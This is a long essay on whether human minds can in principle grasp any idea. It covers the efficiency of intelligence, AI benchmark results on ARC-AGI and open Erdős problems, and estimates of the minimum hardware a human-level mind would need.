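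Deutsch told Patel that someone could probably transfer a fully human mind to an ape by intricately changing its neurons, although he thinks this would be highly immoral because it would create a person with a deficient brain. He suggested that the ape's smaller memory might not matter much, since people use only a little of what they know at any one time. During the interview, for example, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano.

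On Deutsch's account, animals lack the right program. A wolf can chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen because its genes contain a sophisticated program for doing so, and another wolf in the same circumstances would do the same. A dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it comes free, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out. Neither animal can tell a story, which he regards as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

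### Where does the program come from?

Another commenter on Egan's interview pointed out that the chess program Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware. The computer is equally universal whichever program it runs, but a 400-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

A universal computer runs the programs it is given, but a mind has to create new explanations. Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that a mind able to create some explanations could in time create any. Popper's account of guessing and criticism doesn't establish this. Suppose one mind has to look for the right idea among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and another among only a thousand. Both minds guess and criticize, but the first may need about 10²⁷ times as many guesses. The two minds differ in efficiency, but Deutsch lists only speed and memory as ways that minds can differ.

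Deutsch could reply that ways of guessing are ideas too, so a mind can criticize and improve them. He does say that a thinking program must choose its ideas by its own methods and criteria. The first mind could then become more efficient. But it would still have to find the better method, and Levin's search shows how long that can take without guidance.

Learning a method is much easier than discovering it. A person who had never heard of elimination might face 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations when solving 1,000 odd-or-even equations, but a teacher could explain the method in an afternoon. Egan's claim is therefore much more plausible if the aliens are willing to teach us than if we have to rediscover what they know. Teaching us would also require patience from the aliens, just as a person trying to teach an ant would have to do nearly all the work.

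People already seem to differ in what they can learn. Patel said that 21 to 24% of Americans were in the lowest group in a national literacy survey and could not do things like find the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, unless they had brain damage, they could if they learned enough of the surrounding culture, including its physics, mathematics and logic. They might never want to, like an acquaintance of his who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak because they were forced to migrate.

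Patel wasn't convinced, and cited a correlation of 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families, about as high as the correlation between the same people's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads different parents to treat them alike. As Patel objected, this would mean researchers had missed a trait that parents reliably respond to.

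Patel's evidence is stronger on why people's scores differ than on whether there are ideas a slow learner could never reach. But if Deutsch can attribute every failure to a lack of interest, a different culture or an injury, it is hard to see what could count against his theory. He said that a related claim, that all interesting problems are soluble, is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.

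### A finite life

No brain has the endless tape of a universal Turing machine. Deutsch told Patel that he doesn't mean "any" literally when he says we could run "any" program. Everyone dies, and for some large sets of cities, finding the shortest route between them would take longer than the age of the universe. But he insists that running out of time or memory is different from being unable to perform a kind of computation.

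An actual person with a notebook may be unable to think everything a greater mind thinks. Legg proved that a short predictor can't learn every complex sequence, even with unlimited time, so a brain with a fixed memory would never learn some patterns. A notebook could hold a longer predictor, but someone would have to supply it, and the person would be back to copying symbols.

Working memory may be a tighter limit. Another commenter on Egan's interview argued that conscious understanding requires us to model several things at once, which a notebook doesn't help us do. People can hold only about five items in mind at once. Twenty interacting parts form 190 pairs, and a group of five contains ten, so someone would need to study at least 19 groups of five to see every pair together. Mathematicians get around this by giving a group of parts a single name and reasoning with the name. That works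 well when the parts follow a common rule, but not when each pair interacts in its own way.

Deutsch told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubted that this would be easy.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described some of the difficulties of linking brains to computers much earlier, in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that a link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and extremely precise placement of electrodes. He thought that simply putting more receivers into an adult brain would not work, but that it might help if they were in place while the brain was developing. These are practical obstacles, and they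 don't refute a claim about what is possible in principle. But if a person needs a different brain to grasp an idea, they can't grasp it with the brain they have now.

A patient person also needs enough memory. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating loop of tape than a person. To live indefinitely it would have to keep growing, and he wondered how much kinship it would then feel with the mind it used to be. So Egan's patient reader might understand the aliens only after becoming very different from the person who opened the notebook.

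The universe may also limit how much anyone can compute. When Patel raised this, Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about every ten years, and that even a real limit would not be built into our brains. This is a good reply to someone who thinks humans are inferior to other minds, because the same limit would apply to those minds.

### A dog that thinks a million times faster

Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours. He leaves the question open but plainly expects the answer to be no. He uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more profound that he finds hard to describe.

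A simple calculation supports his suspicion. A million is about 2²⁰, so a blind search that runs a million times faster can cover every combination of only about 20 more yes-or-no choices in the same time. If the dog in Deutsch's example has no program for getting out of a bush except shaking itself, speeding it up won't give it another way to get out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be better or faster at the things they can do. The and words "in practice" make this definition compatible with Egan's view. In a discussion of the book, someone asked whether a quality superintelligence was just a much faster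 version of a human, since a person can carry out any program by hand.

A quality superintelligence could be more efficient rather than faster. *Quality superintelligence*, a short reference entry by Pablo and Leo based on Bostrom's book, defines such a system as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Hall's paper-and-pencil superintelligence would not meet this definition because it is slow, even though a fast copy taking the same steps would.

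Bostrom also thinks that each kind could eventually lead to the other. A human mind running a million times faster could spend centuries of its own time designing a better mind. A dog's mind at the same speed presumably couldn't, so only minds above some threshold could match greater minds this way. This may be the threshold Egan has in mind.

If Egan's threshold exists, the first species to cross it would be the first to build a civilization, and would probably be only just above it. Early computers were similarly feeble, but universal. Egan's critics find it suspicious that the threshold should lie at almost exactly the level our ancestors needed to build an agricultural civilization, but for this reason the apparent coincidence is only weak evidence against a threshold. This doesn't show that a threshold exists.

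Even a mind above the threshold might achieve very little. Deutsch believes that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors could think creatively but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If he is right, universality puts no lower limit on what a mind accomplishes.

### Universality and the efficiency floor

Hall's example concerns speed more than efficiency, because the person with the pencil takes essentially the same steps as the program. A better test would be a person who tried to reach an alien theory by writing down every possible string of letters.

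A patient person with a notebook would eventually find the theory if some test could identify it. We therefore can't define a minimum efficiency for intelligence by listing testable answers that wasteful minds could never reach. Whether the search counts as intelligent still depends on whether we define intelligence by performance or by efficiency.

The ant example also doesn't show that there must be a lower bound. Someone who finds it absurd to treat the ant as our equal can say that the emulated program understands and the ant doesn't, however many steps the program takes.

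Deutsch's own view gives little support to exhaustive search. He describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas too large to go through exhaustively, in which people create and revise their objectives as they go. The machine that tests every string of letters can't do this because its test has to be fixed before it starts, so by his standard it would not be thinking, however fast it ran.

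## What happens when AI systems spend more computation on an answer?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use more computation on a question by writing out more reasoning before it answers. It can also make many separate attempts, then check them and choose one.

Making more attempts resembles exhaustive search, except that the model doesn't try every possible string. Its training makes promising attempts far more likely than nonsense. Running a thousand attempts instead of one therefore combines learning with brute force, and changing the number of attempts changes the mixture.

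### The price of a puzzle

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper about a later version of the test. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 5% in 2024.

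OpenAI's o3 did far better in December of that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 private puzzles at two settings. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
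| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

At the high-compute setting, o3 made about 170 times as many attempts, but still used about 56,000 tokens on each. Its computation doubled between seven and eight times, and its score rose by an average of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling. Chollet guessed that a second model evaluated the attempts, and pointed out that such an evaluator can make mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

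Chollet called the result a breakthrough and said it wasn't just brute force, because no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same result. But ARC Prize, the organization he co-founded to run the test, limited spending on its public leaderboard to $10,000. The cheaper run cost $2,680 in total and took first place, while the other cost $456,000, far over the limit. ARC Prize also began to require a measure of efficiency, such as cost, with every reported score. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve the same kind of puzzles.

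At its high-compute setting, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles in every hundred, so it was more intelligent if intelligence is defined by performance, but much less intelligent if it is defined as success divided by computation. Supporters of both definitions accept the figures in the table, so more tests would not settle which definition is right.

At its expensive setting, o3 still failed to solve about 9% of a separate set of 400 public puzzles, although people find the unsolved ones straightforward. These failures are better evidence about its intelligence than its price is, because even a wasteful reasoner that understood the puzzles should eventually get the easy ones right. Chollet cited failures on very easy tasks as a reason to deny that o3 had human-level general intelligence.

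Money is also an unstable measure of efficiency. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, put the cost of the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for the same run because it later recalculated the cost using other models' prices. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model, so the tested version never had its own list price.

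Even so, costs have fallen sharply since then. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, a verified result that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is a higher score than o3 achieved on its expensive setting, and nearly 9,000 times cheaper.

Some of the saving may come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can have a model generate millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. It also reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, called the number 6 magenta, which matches the test's color code, although the prompt had not mentioned that code. If a model has practiced this much, much of the search happened before the test, and the price per puzzle excludes it, just as it would exclude the work of filling in a lookup table.

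### Counting moves but not computation

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim by playing. Efficiency is built into the score. For each completed level, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline, the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The official scorer limits each level to 115%, as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing such games, explains. Later levels count for more.

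The test's designers treat the number of actions as a single measure of the data, time, computation and risk that a system needs. That number reflects how much experience the system needs, but it doesn't measure computation. Reasoning and other internal work don't count as actions, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also notes.

Suppose a level takes ten moves and each move is one of five keys, which gives about 9.8 million possible sequences. Trying them in the game would score almost nothing. But a system that had worked out the rules could try every sequence in a simulation, enter only the one that wins, and get full marks for an exhaustive search. It would have to learn how the game works first, so a system that never builds a model of the game would still score poorly.

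When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

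The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on games it solved with both harnesses, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

More reasoning per move could also reduce the total cost, probably because better moves finish a game sooner. With the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at the maximum setting. More reasoning did not always raise the score, however. The "low" setting scored only 17.5%, lower than with no reasoning.

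At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It was therefore more efficient than people by the designers' measure, but much less efficient by cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human participants received about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed. ARC Prize values the energy a participant's brain used at less than a tenth of a cent per game, though a fair comparison would need Astra's energy use rather than its price.

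ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency, but it does not claim that Astra's efficient performance on the games shows human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is more open-ended.

### Repeated attempts at open problems

In mathematics, an AI system with a reliable way to check its answers can keep trying until the budget runs out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a trial by the research organization Epoch AI. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularized. Five AI models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. One model, Astra, solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the others solved none.

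Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

All these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Spending roughly ten times as much added three solutions to the first two, although some of the money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again.

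If each attempt has the same probability p of success, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one third, three attempts are enough about 70% of the time, and ten are enough 98% of the time. Repetition therefore helps with problems like 548. It adds little for problem 74, which Astra solved every time, and it is rarely worth the computation when p is close to zero. If the 56 unsolved problems had an average p of 2%, the probability that all 172 attempts would fail is only about 3%.

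These figures show only roughly how much more search helps, because Epoch AI varied the budgets and the set-up. Some attempts may also have failed at writing the proof in Lean rather than at the mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in 18 pages, but the Lean version of the proof took 1.2 million lines.

OpenAI's own figures look much better. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the ten solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total. But that estimate covers only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that companies often don't disclose how many problems their systems attempted, so nobody can calculate the cost of the failures.

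One AI system may solve a problem that another has repeatedly failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026. Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. At least five of the 17 must be among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. The page doesn't list how much computation the new solutions took, so they could reflect better methods, more search or both.

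Astra's attempts were also very different from a blind search, which would have had no realistic chance of finding even a short proof. After a first look, Bloom thought that its six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contained three. We therefore can't conclude from these successes how to regard a machine that has no learned guidance.

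They don't settle whether Astra understood its proofs either. Problem 1, from 1931, concerns how large the numbers in a set must be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture using matrices. A proof checker can establish that a proof is correct without anyone having understood it. Lean, the checker used here, confirmed Astra's proof before mathematicians had properly understood it, and Bloom found the argument more natural after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrays of points.

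### Learning as saved time

Achille and Soatto (2025) conclude in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that, for problems with a reliable checker, the value of learning is the time it saves, because exhaustive search needs no learning.

Their theory builds on Levin's universal search, in which every extra bit in a solution's description doubles the work. A system that has seen many solutions can give their common parts short names, as mathematicians do with a theorem they use often. New solutions that use those parts then have shorter descriptions, so the search reaches them sooner. Achille and Soatto express the gain as

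log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where h is the chain of steps that solves the problem, D is the past data, and I(h : D) is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of h. If a solution takes 40 bits to describe without training and 25 with it, training makes the search 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times faster.

Their measure of time divides the number of steps by the probability of success, so a lucky guess gives no advantage. Suppose a machine has to find a 30-bit password. Searching all the possibilities takes about a billion steps. Guessing the first ten bits and searching through the other twenty takes about a million, but the guess is right only once in 1,024 attempts. The measure is therefore about a billion for both methods.

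Achille and Soatto advise against sampling chains of reasoning and running each to the end until one succeeds, because one bad attempt could run almost forever. It is better to keep several attempts going and divide the time between them. Another option is to stop attempts at suitable time limits and start again, which works nearly as well as using the best possible limit.

There is a limit to how much time learning can save. If the past data and the new problem come from the same process, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest program that describes that process. For example, if a 30-bit program generated every problem, training could make the search at most about a billion times faster. Learning can therefore save the most time in a complicated world, where there is more to learn.

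The theory also implies that a system with more time needs to learn less. Suppose an untrained search would take 2⁴⁰ steps. A system limited to 2²⁰ steps must have learned at least 20 relevant bits, one limited to 2³⁰ steps needs at least 10, and one allowed 2⁴⁰ steps needs none. Achille and Soatto call systems that succeed by brute force, without insight, "savants". They warn that building ever larger models and judging them only by accuracy could lead toward savants. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation and penalizing slow solutions during training.

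This is a warning about what could happen, not a measurement of existing systems. The theory sets a minimum on what a system must learn, but a system may learn much more. Brute force is also a weak substitute for learning on this scale, since the 170-fold increase in o3's computation could replace only about seven bits of learning.

A more basic problem is that a system can save time without having insight. If the past data contain the complete solution, the speed-up is as large as possible, so a giant lookup table would count as having learned a great deal. Achille and Soatto distinguish useful shortcuts from rote memory, but one bit of either counts equally in their formula. They describe an animal that has no time to work out the laws of physics and instead memorizes how fast a feather falls. The rule is quick and helps the animal survive, but it would fail in a vacuum, where a feather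 falls as fast as a stone.

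## How far are the minds we can build from the least that would suffice?

Training reduces the computation an AI system needs to solve a problem, but can't eliminate it. Even with the best possible program, a machine can be too small to think at a given level and speed. Estimates of the minimum hardware range from a chip made in 1982 to thousands of modern graphics cards.

### Why there must be a floor

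In his article for the Foresight Institute, Hall asks how far a mind could improve without faster hardware. He imagines a self-improving AI running in a Chinese Room. It can rewrite its rule book and add any number of cards and files, but the man following the rules can't flip the cards any faster. Hall measures intelligence in a way that includes speed, then divides by the number of operations per second to get the program's efficiency. If efficiency could rise without limit, a good enough rule book would let the man think as fast as a computer, or faster. Hall considers this clearly impossible, so he concludes that efficiency has an upper limit. If each operation can contribute only a limited amount of thinking, a given amount of thinking per second needs a minimum number of operations per second.

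The extra cards and files weaken this argument. With enough of them, the man could use Block's lookup table, which takes only one or two small steps for each character the other person types. At one step a second, he could read a fifty-character question and copy out a fifty-character answer in about two minutes. He can't do this because the table wouldn't fit in the universe. The minimum is therefore a combination of processing and memory, and more of one can sometimes make up for less of the other.

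Hall's conclusion is still right, because even someone using the table has to read the question and write the answer. It also follows from a more general argument. A task of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so any program that can do the task on a given machine has a maximum number of steps it takes on any input. That maximum is a whole number, so at least one program must have the lowest.

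Hall also expects every well-defined problem to have a best algorithm. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems with inputs of unlimited size have none, because for every program that solves them, there is a much faster one. But a mind with a limited life only meets inputs of limited size, so Blum's proof does not rule out a best algorithm for the problems it faces.

### A chip from 1982

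These arguments show that a floor exists, but not how high it is. The lowest estimate comes from Yudkowsky. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much more people could get from existing hardware by improving only the algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He wouldn't be surprised if human designers could do it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

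Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, knew of no written argument for either guess. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives two objections to the first, one about vision and one about memory.

A machine that sees through a camera seems to need at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is already too much for a 286. In an online discussion, someone calculated whether the chip could catch a ball thrown from a few meters away. Even a crude filter needs nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel, which would take the chip about 14 microseconds. At that rate, a small image of 320 by 240 pixels would take 1.1 seconds. Estimating the ball's path takes three images, so the ball would land long before the chip had finished.

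An engineer with experience in computer vision replied that nobody would program such a slow machine that way. It could check one pixel in 16 until it found the thrower, which would take about 0.07 seconds by the same reckoning, and then examine only the area around the ball. People do something similar, since we see sharply only at the center of our vision. The first calculation therefore applies to only one method of seeing, and other methods may need far less computation. Thinking also doesn't require sight, since blind people can think.

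Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, or about 134 million bits. That is less than a seventh of what Turing guessed would be enough for five minutes of conversation. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind to manage with so little stored knowledge. A mind can sometimes work out what it hasn't stored, but he thinks a 286 is too slow for that.

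Intuitions about such limits have been badly wrong before. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a brain far smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a human. Byrnes finds this plausible because he thinks a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. Christiano thought a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could conceivably outcompete human scientists. But human brains are probably better suited to science than to chess, and he said it was unclear how much better.

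### Estimates from the brain

Byrnes himself gives a 75% probability that a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, would be enough to run, at human speed, an AI that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate is for three years after people widely know how to build such an AI. The card performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second.

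He starts from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on how much computation would match the human brain. One of Carlsmith's methods is to count the signals that pass through synapses and multiply by the operations needed to reproduce the effect of each. Byrnes chooses lower values:

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
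| Operations per signal | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper limit, because engineers who understood how the brain learns would not have to copy its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but would take vastly longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the multiplication.

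In a later addition, Byrnes gives an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC, yet in the 1990s less faithful imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs. If brains are similar, an exact copy might need over a hundred times more computation than a good-enough program. Byrnes suggests a factor of about 100, but admits that he has no justification for the number.

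Some people reach much higher estimates from the brain's energy use. Discarding a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and they expect evolution to have brought the brain fairly close to that minimum. Byrnes replies that a nerve fiber spends energy just moving a signal from one place to another, which isn't computation. Carlsmith reports that a typical signal in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for discarding one bit. If the brain were near that minimum, each signal would have to discard billions of bits, which is hard to believe.

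### How much does a mind have to store?

Byrnes's estimate for memory is much more speculative. He guesses that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, fits into 100 gigabytes and contains about 100 times as much knowledge of things like grammar, celebrities and insects as any person has. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about one gigabyte. He thinks at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold at most about ten gigabytes, which is less than 100 billion bits. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would also accumulate about ten gigabytes.

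This implies that the brain has about a thousand synapses for every bit it stores. Byrnes suggests that this is because synapses compute as well as store. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for it. Many small patches of the brain's visual area probably each have to learn separately to detect edges, whereas a computer program can learn this once and apply it everywhere.

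In June 2024, Byrnes published two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The compressed text of that many books would fill about three gigabytes, and Peek also remembered phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes therefore raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He also acknowledged that a mind may need much more memory than its knowledge takes up, because learning may involve tracking a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right.

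Byrnes kept his 75% estimate, though the corrections weaken the case for it. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of the 100 gigabytes would have to go in the computer's main memory, which the card reads much more slowly. Byrnes argues that a mind uses little of its knowledge at any moment. A friend may have to remind you of an old drawing before you notice that a painting looks like it, which would not happen if your brain checked every memory several times a second. The slower memory would therefore matter less if the program can predict which memories it will need next.

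Commenters on his post also pointed out that a graphics card reaches its full speed only when it can reuse each number it fetches many times. A program that had to fetch a new number for every operation, as a direct copy of the brain's connections might, would need about 100 cards. Another commenter allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses and estimated that the hardware would require 960 data-center processors and cost perhaps $50 million.

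Byrnes doubts that AI needs to imitate the brain so closely. He estimates that about a tenth of the cortex does roughly what GPT-3 did, and that this tenth uses about 3 × 10¹² operations in a third of a second, which may be how long a thought takes. GPT-3 used about a tenth as many operations to process a piece of text once and adjust its parameters. But the comparison assumes that a thought and one of these training steps achieve about the same amount, and nobody knows how to check that.

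When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 3,000 times his limit. Their question asked about the first five years after such a system appeared and required less ability than he had in mind. He thought they might be picturing a larger version of existing models rather than a better design. The two estimates are of different things, because the least hardware that would suffice depends on the best possible program, and the first program that works may be far from the best.

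### Trading time for hardware

All these figures are for thinking at human speed. The table shows how long different machines would take to do one second of that thinking, if it needed as many operations as each estimate implies.

| Machine | Operations per second | Byrnes, 10¹⁴ | Carlsmith, 10¹⁵ | Metaculus, 3 × 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a pencil | 1 | 3 million years | 32 million years | 9.5 billion years |
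| Chip like the 286 | about 1 million | 3 years | 32 years | 9,500 years |
| Home computer from 1995 | about 100 million | 12 days | 4 months | 95 years |
| RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 1.2 seconds | 12 seconds | 1 hour |

The old chip would need a lot of external storage, but the storage wouldn't have to be fast. Suppose each second of thought involved reading all ten gigabytes of a person's knowledge 100 times. Spread over three years, that is only about 10,000 bytes a second, which a hard disk from the 1980s could deliver. The mind would still need the storage, because it could not work out a lost observation, such as the name of a friend's husband, however much time it had.

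If Byrnes is right, a machine like the 286 with enough disk storage could have run a mind as capable as von Neumann's, although a day's worth of thought would have taken it more than 250,000 years. In that sense, people have for decades had enough processing power for a mind but lacked the program.

### A design can exist and still be hard to find

In the final version of his essay on complexity, Aaronson added the mathematician Gil Kalai's point that an efficient program for passing the Turing test could exist even if finding it is intractable. The brain might then be easy to simulate, but only with a program that humans could never write. If designing a mind is like guessing the key to a good cipher, the fact that a mind can run on little hardware would not help us build one.

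Evolution produced at least one efficient design, the brain, but it had enormous resources. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the process. They calculated that a computer simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to finish in one year, depending on how detailed the simulation was. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines put the total at about 10⁴¹ operations, which would take a billion RTX 4090s nearly 40 billion years.

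This still takes far less computation than blind search. With 10⁴¹ operations, a blind search could cover only programs of up to about 136 bits. Even with all the computation the universe could have performed, it could have reached only about 400 bits.

Engineers might need much less computation than evolution did. They could select directly for intelligence, while evolution also had to select for things like resistance to disease, and they can study brains that already work. But repeating evolution could also take more computation than these estimates, which leave out most of the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings and assume that evolution would succeed again. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent observers would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet even if it failed on nearly all others. Octopuses and crows became fairly clever independently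 of our ancestors, which suggests that the early steps toward intelligence aren't so rare. This is weaker evidence about the later steps, since only one lineage has developed science.

Learning within a single life takes far less computation. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, growing from a newborn into a competent adult over twenty years takes about 6 × 10²², less than developers used to train GPT-3. That would be about 20 times the computation in a year of the adult's work. For AI models like those of the early 2020s, the writer Holden Karnofsky estimated that the equivalent ratio was several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

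On these figures, repeating evolution would take more than a billion billion times as much computation as raising a child. A newborn's brain already has a design that makes learning efficient. The practical question is how much of that extra computation engineers can avoid without starting from such a design.

### Is it intractable to learn to think like a human?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems people build in the near future will be "decoys" at best.

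The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns an engineer who wants to build such a system by learning from examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer's method must produce a program of limited size whose choices are at least slightly better than chance. This sounds like a modest goal, and the proof grants the engineer idealized conditions, so they conclude that the task would be at least as hard in real life.

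They then compare the task with a problem that theorists have good reason to think has no quick solution. Someone receives a stream of labelled strings of 0s and 1s and must decide whether some small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

A fast, general learning method would solve this problem quickly. We could run the method on some of the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. The program would do better than chance if a perfect program existed, and could not otherwise. But the problem probably has no quick solution, and if the theorists are right about that, no such learning method can exist.

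Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is the step from human behavior to arbitrary data. The informal argument is about what people do in various situations, but the formal version requires the learning method to work on any examples that a computer can generate quickly. A method could learn human behavior very well and still fail on the strings in the hard problem.

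If the proof were sound, the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to recognize photographs, which AI systems did years ago, or even to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than medium gray. Guerzhoy compares this reasoning to a common mistake about logic, which is to assume that a particular case is hard because it belongs to a family that contains hard cases. Checking whether a set of conditions is consistent is hard in general, but it is easy when each condition involves only two statements.

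Human behavior has much structure. Chess players make legal moves, and the scenes people see contain regular patterns. An AI system can have built-in tendencies that suit this structure, as networks designed for images do. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behavior precisely and showing that no learning method has tendencies that suit it.

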